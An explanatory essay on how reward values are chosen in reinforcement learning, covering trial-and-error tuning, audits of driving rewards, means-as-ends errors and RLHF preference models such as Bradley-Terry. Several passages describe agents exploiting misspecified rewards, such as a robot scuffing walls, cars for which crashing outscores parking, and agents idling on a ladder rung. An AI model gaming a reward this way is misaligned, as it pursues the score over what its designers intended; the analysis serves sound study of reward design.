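Most designers set rewards by writing down plausible numbers, training a system and adjusting the numbers until it behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and reported that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

### Trial and error step by step

The designer lists the outcomes that matter, gives each one a number and adds up the results. Suppose a warehouse robot receives 10 for each parcel it delivers, −2 each time it scuffs a wall and −0.1 for each second it takes. After training, the robot cuts a corner and scuffs the wall on every trip, because the careful route takes 30 seconds longer, which reduces the reward by 3, while a scuff reduces it by only 2. The designer changes the penalty for a scuff to −5 and trains the robot again. It now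 takes the careful route, so the designer stops adjusting the values.

The new penalty only had to be larger than 3 to change the robot's behaviour, so the improvement is no evidence that a scuffed wall is as bad as 50 seconds of delay. In a building where the careful route takes 60 seconds longer, the robot will scuff the walls again, because the delay penalty of 6 exceeds the scuffing penalty of 5.

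For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues asked researchers who had trained simulated cars how they had chosen their rewards. All eight teams that described the process had written a weighted sum and then revised it until they were satisfied with how the car drove. Knox and colleagues object that this procedure changes the problem to suit one method of solving it, when a reward function is supposed to define the problem. They also suspect that designers tune the reward on short training runs and then train for longer with the final version, without having checked its effects over that time.

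They accept trial and error for tuning a shaping reward, provided it stays separate from the true reward, and for correcting the true reward after the designer learns something about the goal itself. For example, changing the scuff penalty from −2 to −5 would be legitimate if seeing the damaged walls made the designer realise how much they minded the damage.

Language-model trainers also set reward values by hand. Jain, Singhvi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Framework for Custom Reward Functions in Job Application Evaluation*, trained a small model to screen job applications. Their reward has a weight of 0.4 on the decision to select or reject, and 0.2 each on the score the model gives, its matching of skills and its assessment of experience. On the decision, selecting a suitable candidate earns +2 and wrongly rejecting one earns −2. Harsher penalties in early runs had made the model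 too pessimistic, so the team reduced them. The final model got 91.4% of 104 test applications right, compared with 89.4% before reinforcement learning, a difference of about two applications. The applications were synthetic. The team gives no figures for the failed runs, so other designers cannot tell from this work which penalties are too harsh.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues studied the effects of trial and error in Hungry Thirsty, a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent's aim is to be fed for as many of them as possible. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. On every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then cannot eat until it goes to the water and drinks.

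A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one each for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, match the aim exactly. Designers often add rewards for drinking or penalties for hunger because these can speed up learning.

Booth and colleagues filled the four places with values between −1 and 1 and dropped the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained agents on each one with Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimated return for every action in every state. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and trained again.

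Some reward functions worked well under one setting and badly under another. With rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0.1, agents were fed for an average of roughly 43 to 51 steps per training episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 2 to 10 at 0.99. The zero point may explain the difference. An endless run of −1 adds up to −5 at a discount factor of 0.8 and to −100 at 0.99, so an agent whose estimates start near 0 has much more to correct at 0.99.

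Booth and colleagues ranked all 5,196 reward functions under each setting and compared the rankings to see how common such reversals were. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate gave values between 0.04 and 0.12. Random variation between training runs also lowers these values, and averaging ten runs removes only part of that variation. The evidence for the individual reversals is stronger, because Booth and colleagues repeated the most extreme ones 1,000 times.

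Changing the algorithm had similar effects. For 107 reward functions written by people, the rankings under four algorithms had correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Agents trained with one of these functions, which had rewards of −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, stayed fed for an average of 19 to 37 steps per episode with DDQN, a successor to DQN, and for at most 12 with A2C.

When researchers compare algorithms, tuning the rewards with their own algorithm and then testing a rival on the same rewards puts the rival at a disadvantage unrelated to its quality. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and a second, adjustable one to help the algorithm learn, then judging every algorithm by the first.

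### How experts chose the numbers

The 107 reward functions came from an observation study of 30 people at four American research universities. They were 17 doctoral students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. All had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty while thinking aloud. The best ten entries earned a $10 bonus.

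Booth and colleagues then computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward function and checked whether it kept the agent fed as well as the policy for the plain 0, 0, 1, 1 reward. This test excludes failures of learning, so a poor result means the reward values themselves describe the wrong task. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 passed with food and water in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed with food and water in opposite corners, leaving 16 (53%) that were invalid as specifications of the task.

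One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty. The resulting rewards were 1 for neither, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so if the food is nine steps from the water, a typical trip consists of nine steps to the food at 0.3, one step of eating at 1 and nine hungry and thirsty steps back at −1. The total is −5.3. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking can earn up to 5.7 in the same 19 steps, so the best policy is never to eat.

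Of the 30 participants, 83% judged how good each state was in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid specifications. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, so a small reward that it can collect 200 times can outweigh a large one that it can rarely reach, even if the rewards rank the states correctly.

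The participants also made the task harder than necessary. Every available algorithm could learn from the plain reward, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties for intermediate states. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average, and often abandoned a better one than they submitted. One participant tried reward values of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, which kept DDQN agents fed for about 28 steps per episode, but then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100, with which the agents hardly ate.

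Booth and colleagues classified 15 of 22 eligible participants as having overfitted their rewards, meaning that their final choice suited a particular algorithm at the expense of others. This was a low bar, because a participant counted if any earlier attempt beat the final one under any of three standard algorithms by 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. The count of invalid specifications is stronger evidence because it does not depend on such a threshold. Both counts come from one artificial game that participants had an hour to work on, but the game was also far simpler than most tasks for which people design rewards.

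### Checking a reward with an indifference point

Any reward function for Hungry Thirsty can be checked against the task's known aim. Driving has no agreed formula for a good trip, but people have views about acceptable risk. Knox and colleagues use those views to test a reward function by running von Neumann and Morgenstern's method in reverse. They start from the reward values, calculate which gamble has the same value as a sure outcome, and ask whether people would accept that gamble.

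The test compares three drives. In one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the last it stays parked. If p is the probability of success at the indifference point, the returns satisfy

parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash.

Collecting the terms in p and in 1 − p gives

p / (1 − p) = (parked − crash) / (success − parked).

The left side is the number of successful trips per crash at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. A successful trip covers the full distance and a crash covers half of it, so the distance driven per collision is

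(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

Suppose every trip is 10 km long, a successful trip returns +100, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −400. Driving breaks even with staying parked at four successful trips per crash, or a success probability p of 0.8. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, the break-even distance per collision is 4.5 × 10 = 45 km. A car that crashes every 50 km would therefore have a higher expected return from driving than from staying parked, even though the crash penalty is four times the success reward.

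If the designer wants driving to break even at one collision per million kilometres, which is 99,999.5 successful trips per crash, the return for a crash has to be −9,999,950.

As with utilities, only the relative sizes of the gaps between the three returns affect the result.

### The audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied the test to research on reinforcement learning for driving published between 2017 and 2020. They reviewed 19 papers, examined ten in detail and could calculate the returns for nine. In seven of the nine, a crash halfway through the trip had a higher return than staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. These seven have no break-even distance, because driving has a higher return than staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash.

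The cause is the same failure to consider how rewards accumulate that Booth and colleagues saw in their participants. In one paper, the car earned up to 5 points every tenth of a second for its speed and lost 10 points for a collision, as much as it could earn in two tenths of a second. Knox and colleagues put the return for crashing halfway at 601.5 and for staying parked at −50. Another reward function, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gave 1 point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 for total collision damage. Crashing halfway through a 1 km trip returned 501, and staying parked returned 0.

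The two remaining reward functions ranked the outcomes correctly but were very lenient. One was for crossing an intersection, with returns of 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put and −10.1 for a crash. Its ratio is 9.1/1.8, or about 5, and with a path of only 20 metres driving breaks even at one collision per 0.11 km. The other, for driving through crowds, breaks even at 1.02 km. (The paper prints a return of −516 for this crash, but the stated reward formula gives about −2,342, and the result of 1.02 km requires that value.)

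For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported collisions for that age group by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drivers would earn as much reward by driving as by staying parked.

These figures are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several papers, and they added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. The two lenient reward functions were for short manoeuvres in risky places, where people also crash more often per kilometre, but that can hardly explain a factor of 2,000. All nine reward functions scored a completed trip above both a crash and a parked car, so a system able to drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The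 flaw matters when a system drives imperfectly and must decide which risks to take.

A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found that most driving papers still added the terms of the reward together, and that nine others used weights tuned by hand. It criticises plain addition for treating safety and progress as equally important, which is not quite right, because the size of the collision penalty acts as a weight even when nobody calls it one. It also rightly criticises many papers for using the same penalty for a minor bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The survey did not repeat the comparison between crashing and staying parked, so it cannot show whether the proportion has changed. Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method of validating rewards, the manual checks from Knox and colleagues, which they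 consider impractical in a domain as complex as driving.

### Large penalties and cars that refuse to move

A designer might defend a mild crash penalty on the grounds that a severe one would stop the car from learning. The car crashes often early in training, so if the penalty for each crash were 10 million, it would do better to stay parked. It would then never get the practice that would make driving worthwhile.

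Knox and colleagues reply that no fixed penalty solves this problem, because the right degree of leniency depends on how well the car currently drives. With +100 for success and 0 for staying parked, a car that crashes on half its trips will keep driving only if the crash penalty is below 100. Once it crashes on one trip in 100, it will drive under any penalty below 9,900, so a penalty of 100 gives it almost no incentive to improve before setting out. The designer would have to keep raising the penalty as the car learned, even though the definition of a good trip should not depend on the driver's skill.

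They suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or using shaping rewards with a guarantee, such as potential-based shaping. Another option is to fix the true penalty in advance, begin training with a smaller one, and raise it in stages to the true value, so that the final policy is still held to the true penalty.

The argument is sound as far as specification goes, but Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that cars can learn this way. Learning may be difficult for two reasons. At one collision per million kilometres, a car making 10 km trips crashes about once in 100,000 trips, so ordinary experience contains very little information about crashes, the outcome that matters most. When a crash does occur, its penalty is 100,000 times the usual reward, and rare, huge targets like this disrupted learning in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiment with binary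 numbers.

### When exact values matter

For some tasks, almost any reasonable reward values work. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained more than 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm has to press whichever of four coloured buttons matches the colour on a display. The reward is a bonus for a correct press minus penalties for effort and for the distance between fingertip and button, with a separate weight on each of the three terms.

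Without the effort penalty, Selder and colleagues got a 100% success rate with every bonus weight they tried from 0.5 to 100, although training took about twice as long at 100 as at 8. Changing the weight on distance also made little difference. They describe the range of distance weights as three orders of magnitude, but the values they list run from 0.1 to 10, a factor of 100.

Success was much more sensitive to the weight on the effort penalty. Weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success. With weights above 10, under three of the four ways of measuring effort, the arm either could not do the task or could reach only the nearest button. This is probably because reaching the button and pressing it require the same movement, so the balance between those two terms hardly affects what the arm should do. The effort penalty conflicts with both terms because the arm saves the most effort by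 staying still.

The bonus weight worked over a wide range, but it could still be too small. At 0.25, the arm moved its finger to the button but usually failed to press it. A correct press brings up a new colour, often on a more distant button, so the added distance may have reduced the reward by more than the small bonus increased it. The upper limit also depended on how often the arm could earn the bonus. In a task where the finger had to follow a moving target and earned the bonus at every step, weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well, but a weight of 8 worsened performance.

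*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a task in which a small error ruins the result. It has three states: a waiting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. The agent can try to leave the waiting state but rarely succeeds. From the intermediate state it can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it always returns to the waiting state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

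Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that always tries to move spends, on average, 100 steps waiting, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 99 in those 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result.

Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 5 because reaching it is a sign of progress. Always moving earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 at every step, which is the worst any policy can do.

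If the intermediate state has a reward of x, always moving earns (100 + x)/102 per step, waiting forever earns 0 and staying in the intermediate state earns x. Moving is best for every x between −100 and about 0.99. The designer could therefore set x dozens of points too low without changing the best policy, but setting it 2 points too high would lead the agent to stay in the intermediate state, which is the worst policy.

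Marklund and colleagues describe the error as confusing reward with value, where a state's value includes the rewards expected to follow it. The intermediate state has a low reward, but its value is about 97 points higher than the waiting state's because the goal comes next. If the designer's numbers blend true reward and value, a value share of just over 2% is enough to make the agent stay in the intermediate state. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, leads to the worst outcome if the goal is valuable enough and the waiting state is hard enough to leave.

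The proof covers only this three-state task, but Marklund and colleagues name two features that should make other tasks similarly fragile: the agent cannot often return to the high-reward states, and it can stay in or keep revisiting a state that merely leads to them. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both features. The agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and in the version they discuss, the game ends once the agent completes the level. Agents trained on a reward learned from human judgements climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward gave them credit for being close to success.

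Changing a weight cannot fix every mistake. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the proportion of a route that a car has covered. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway receives the same average reward as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Most passengers would prefer the cancellations, but raising or lowering the weight on progress changes both scores equally. To score the second taxi higher, the designer has to make the second half of the route worth more than the first.

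## Inferring reward values from comparisons and ratings

Designers who don't trust themselves to choose reward values can ask people to judge outcomes and infer the values from their answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this for language models. A model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number. Reinforcement learning then trains the original model to write responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the reward model supplies the rewards that would ordinarily come from the environment, but that designers control this reward function and have to learn it. Raters only pick the better response, so the size of each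 reward depends on an assumption about how people choose.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response i a strength pᵢ above 0 and takes the probability that a rater prefers i to j to be

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

A response with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. Since a neural network can output negative numbers, engineers write pᵢ as exp(rᵢ), where the score rᵢ can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

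P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same. To train the reward model, engineers minimise the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

If the model scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the rejected one, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. The gradient on the scores is also about 2.7 times as large in the second case, because it is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected response.

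If raters compare responses A and B 100 times and choose A 75 times, a model that predicts a probability q for A has an average loss of −0.75 log q − 0.25 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.75. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, in general, training moves the predicted win rates towards the observed ones. The score gap that gives 75% is log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10.

Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so adding 50 to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt.

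The unit depends on how noisy the choices are. The model can be derived by assuming that raters misjudge each response by a random amount and pick the one that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with scale s, the preference probability is σ(gap/s). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry is the special case with s fixed at 1. If tired raters make errors twice as large, a difference in quality that used to produce a 75% preference now produces a 63% preference, and the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.55. The smaller gap weakens the reward relative to the KL penalty in training, even though the responses differ in quality as much as before.

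### How the assumed curve changes the intervals

Statisticians call the curve that turns score gaps into probabilities a link function. The main alternative to the logistic curve is the cumulative normal curve, which follows from assuming that raters' errors have a normal distribution. The two curves convert preference rates into different gaps:

| Preference rate | Gap, logistic curve | Gap, normal curve | Normal gap, rescaled to match at 75% |
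|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.28 | 2.09 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 3.79 |

The curves use different units, which alone would not matter, but they also give the gaps different proportions. Before rounding, the largest gap is 4.2 times the smallest under the logistic curve and 3.4 times under the normal curve.

The choice between a logistic and a normal curve can change a decision. Suppose raters prefer response B to response A 75% of the time and response C to A 99% of the time. On a scale from A to C, B is 24% of the way up under the logistic curve and 29% under the normal curve. These percentages are also the chances of getting C, and otherwise A, at which an agent should be indifferent between gambling and taking B for certain. If the chance of C is 26%, the agent should gamble under the logistic curve and take B under the normal curve.

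More data can in principle show which curve is right, but the two curves make similar predictions. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 91%. Telling the curves apart would take roughly 3,000 comparisons of A with C.

### Why unanimous preferences give no finite gap

The logistic curve approaches 1 but never reaches it. If every rater prefers the first response, the loss is 0.018 at a reward gap of 4 and 0.0003 at a gap of 8, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. The normal curve has the same problem.

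When raters unanimously prefer one response to another, something other than their answers must determine the gap between the two scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. With two responses, a λ of 0.01 gives a gap of 3.9 and a λ of 0.001 gives 5.8. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead keeps preference rates away from 0 and 1 before converting them. A ceiling of 99% limits the gap to 4.6, and a ceiling of 99.9% limits it to 6.9.

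In RLHF, the votes on a pair of responses are usually unanimous because, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. The reward gaps stay finite because the network has to use the same parameters for many pairs. If raters choose the more detailed answer in 75% of similar pairs, the network may learn a moderate gap for all of them. In standard RLHF, the reward model learns about strength of preference only by generalising between pairs in this way.

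### Binary choices, grades and direct ratings

Designers can also ask raters how much better one response is, or ask them to rate each response separately.

| Feedback | What the rater records | What must be assumed to get rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Which response is better | A link function, and equal noise for all pairs |
| Graded preference | Which is better, and a category such as "slightly" | Values for the categories, or boundaries between them |
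| Direct rating | A level for each response | Equal steps between levels, with the same meaning for every prompt and rater |

Grades contain more information than binary choices, but they are still ordinal, so "significantly better" is stronger than "slightly better" by an unknown amount. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to set that amount by hand.

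The first is a margin, which Meta tried for its language model Llama 2. The loss becomes −log σ(gap − m), with m set to 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". These margins space the grades one unit apart, so a gap of 3 under the top grade has the same loss as a gap of 0 under the bottom grade. Since the unit depends on the raters' noise, the same margins would be harder to meet in a dataset with noisier choices.

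The second method, from the HelpSteer2 dataset, multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the grade, so a strong preference counts as three weak ones. If three raters find the first response significantly better and one finds the second slightly better, the weighted vote is 9 to 1. The fitted gap is 2.20, twice the 1.10 that a plain count of 3 to 1 would give.

The third method turns each grade into a target probability, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Under the logistic curve, these correspond to reward gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The step between the top two grades is two and a half times the step between the bottom two, whereas the margins made them equal.

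Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their model divides the range of possible score gaps between two responses into bands, one for each grade. For example, suppose there are five grades with boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the true gap is 1 in favour of the first response. With logistic noise, the model predicts that 27% of raters will call the first response much better, 35% slightly better and 20% about equal to the second, while 13% will call the second slightly better and 5% much better. Training adjusts the scores and boundaries together so that the model's predictions fit the raters' grades.

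On held-out data, the method predicted about 85% of grades to within one level, and it matched or outperformed the hand-set methods on several benchmarks. It estimates the step sizes instead of setting them arbitrarily, but the estimates still depend on the link function and on raters sharing the same boundaries. Unanimity is a problem here too, because if some set of scores and boundaries puts every training example in its correct band, the loss can keep falling as all the numbers grow. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore also need a penalty on large values.

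Training on direct ratings from 1 to 5 treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although the ratings provide no evidence that it is. It also assumes that a rater would give the same rating tomorrow and that other raters mean the same thing by it. Direct ratings look simplest to use because they are already numbers, but earlier researchers mostly avoided them, fearing noise, inconsistent scales and extra effort for raters.

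*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates how strongly raters prefer one response to another without asking them. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, but response time also depends on the rater and on how long the texts take to read. The method therefore ranks comparisons by response time only within groups of similar comparisons, such as all those made by one rater, and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster choices. The order of the gaps also helps to rank the responses. If A beats C strongly but beats B only weakly, B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared B with C.

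In experiments with simulated response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy in predicting choices while using only 61% to 83% as much data. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between raters instead of response times as the sign of preference strength, so the simulations are not evidence that real response times would work as well.

### Pooling raters with different preferences

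The Bradley-Terry model describes choices that vary around a single set of scores, but in practice choices also vary because raters want different things. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if such raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats each alternative. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks below them.

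For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model's best fit therefore ranks B first, about 0.30 above A, which predicts that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. The model's ranking of two responses can thus depend on which other responses are in the data.

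Borda counts also give little weight to how strong a preference is. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college in the United States. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grants and 20% gain 10, mentioning them raises average utility by 1.2 units. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving them out, so the reward model scores mentioning them 1.39 lower than omitting them.

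Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the order of the scores matches the order of average utilities when the differences between raters act like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Without such a condition, no method can always recover the order of average utilities from this kind of comparison data, however much of it there is. The researchers don't claim that average utility is always the better guide. It gives a lot of influence to people with extreme preferences, which can be dangerous. Borda counts have a known weakness too, since voters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

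A reward model can account for disagreement among raters by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the score of response a is normally distributed with mean μₐ and standard deviation sₐ, so the probability that a beats b is Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Responses that raters disagree about get a large standard deviation.

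They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. A version that predicted a full distribution of scores preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time when judged by its average score, but only 13% when judged by the bottom 1% of the distribution. Using the bottom 1%, it agreed with raters in 66% of comparisons about helpfulness, against 68% for the ordinary model.

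### The argument that comparisons omit strength of preference

Whitfill and Slocum argue that the problem exists even with a single person's preferences. In their example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is much better overall if the correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2.

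Their proof generalizes this. When two models differ on two prompts, with A better on the first and B better on the second, a developer who cares more about the first prompt prefers A overall, and one who cares more about the second prefers B. Both developers would label every pair of responses the same way, so their datasets would be identical. Any training algorithm must then give them the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

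The proof assumes that labels contain no errors. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry model, many comparisons of each pair by the same person would be enough to recover that person's utilities up to a constant. This is the best theoretical case for comparisons, because they need no shared rating scale and the frequency of a rater's mistakes shows how far apart two options are in utility.

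The Bradley-Terry model can infer how much better one response is than another only if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that they do. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone would prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both preference rates are close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry would give both improvements about the same value. The difference in value between two responses is also hardest to estimate when the preference rate is close to 100%.

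Whitfill and Slocum instead ask raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected answers from five raters on more than 25,000 pairs and trained models to match the stated amounts. Raters reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer per pair than a binary choice. One preference got a value of 6.34 because the rejected response to a programming question consisted only of "#NAME?". Another, between two adequate explanations of "nuclear family", got 0.13.

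They compared training on the stated amounts with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the language model and so needs no separate reward model. In the cleanest test, raters judged two models that differed on only three prompts and also said which whole model they preferred. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the stated amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO was right 33% of the time.

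In full-scale training on the raters' data, the methods produced the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time against 51.1%. Weighting each pair by the stated amount put the new method ahead, 56.7% to 52.8%. The new method did worse on differences of style, 55.6% against 66.7%, as one would expect if it concentrated on the preferences that raters valued most. A simulation showed a much larger benefit, a 50% higher average reward, but its training labels were the exact differences in reward, which no human rater can supply.

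Money has a natural zero and unit, but using it to measure utility requires new assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that each extra dollar is worth the same to a rater, and they divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation so that every rater's amounts have the same spread. The raters also didn't have to pay the amounts they gave. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley-Terry because the amounts do not follow a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because the model's logistic curve describes the noise in choices between two given responses, and the gaps in value between responses can have any distribution across pairs.

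### Distortion

Even if each person's mistakes reveal strength of preference, pooling many people's choices can hide it. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss in utility with a ratio they call distortion. This is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy that training produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means training could miss half of the achievable utility.

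They put each person's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that the person prefers x to y with probability σ(k × (utility of x − utility of y)). The number k measures how consistent people are. When each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ),

even with unlimited people. At k = 1, someone comparing the best possible response with the worst picks the best 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. At k = 5, they pick it 99.3% of the time, and the bound is 2.53. At k = 10, it is 5.0. More consistent raters make the worst case worse, because their choices show less about how strongly they feel.

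The bound comes from the bend in the logistic curve. Let k be 5, and let 20% of people give response A a utility of 1 and every other response 0. The other 80% give A a utility of 0 and every other response 0.1. The minority's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves their choices only four times as far from an even split, since σ(5) is 0.99 and σ(0.5) is 0.62. Four times as many people prefer the other response, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also win half of their comparisons with each other, so no method can pick out A from the results, even though its average utility is 0.20 and every other response has 0.08.

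RLHF can do worse than the bound. If training can move any distance from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about k when k is large, and never more than the square of the bound. If training must stay close to the reference model, as is usual, the worst case grows exponentially with k. The reward model mainly fits the pairs that appear most often in its training data. When most comparisons involve a response that the trained model can hardly ever produce, the scores of the responses it can produce may end up in the wrong order.

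Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure and matches the bound. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other allowed policy, instead of giving each response a score.

These are worst cases, and populations as awkward as the one above may be rare. Gölz and colleagues also leave open how badly RLHF can do under a limit on drift when raters compare responses drawn from the reference model. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) offers some evidence from real preferences. It treats people's ratings of four coffees as their utilities and simulates one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, and a method that could recommend different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. These losses were well short of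 the theoretical extremes, although choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the possible responses to a prompt.

### Automated raters that predict disagreement

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and these usually return a single verdict. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained such raters to predict what share of people would prefer each response, so that their labels distinguish an evenly divided population from a unanimous one.

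When several labels exist for each pair, the automated rater can learn to output the observed share of labels for the second response. When each pair has only one label, Li and colleagues use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability that the second response is preferred, and y is 1 if it was and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when p matches the share of people who prefer the second response. If that share is 80%, predicting 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for predicting 1 and 0.75 for predicting 0.5.

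With 50,000 labels in total, one label on each of 50,000 pairs worked better than ten labels on each of 5,000. For Gemma-2-9B, training reduced the mean squared error of the predicted shares to 0.076, from 0.126 when the untrained model stated its confidence. Rescaling the untrained model's output probabilities reduced the error to 0.084 and was slightly better than training on one measure of calibration. Training also made the verdicts depend less on the order of the two responses. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were swapped rose from 50% to 90%.

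Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the training labels by answering as randomly chosen personas, so the shares describe a simulated population. On a separate test set with three human experts per pair, the trained Gemma model agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. That test measures how often the model picks the option most experts preferred, but not whether a prediction of 80% means that 80% of people would prefer that option.

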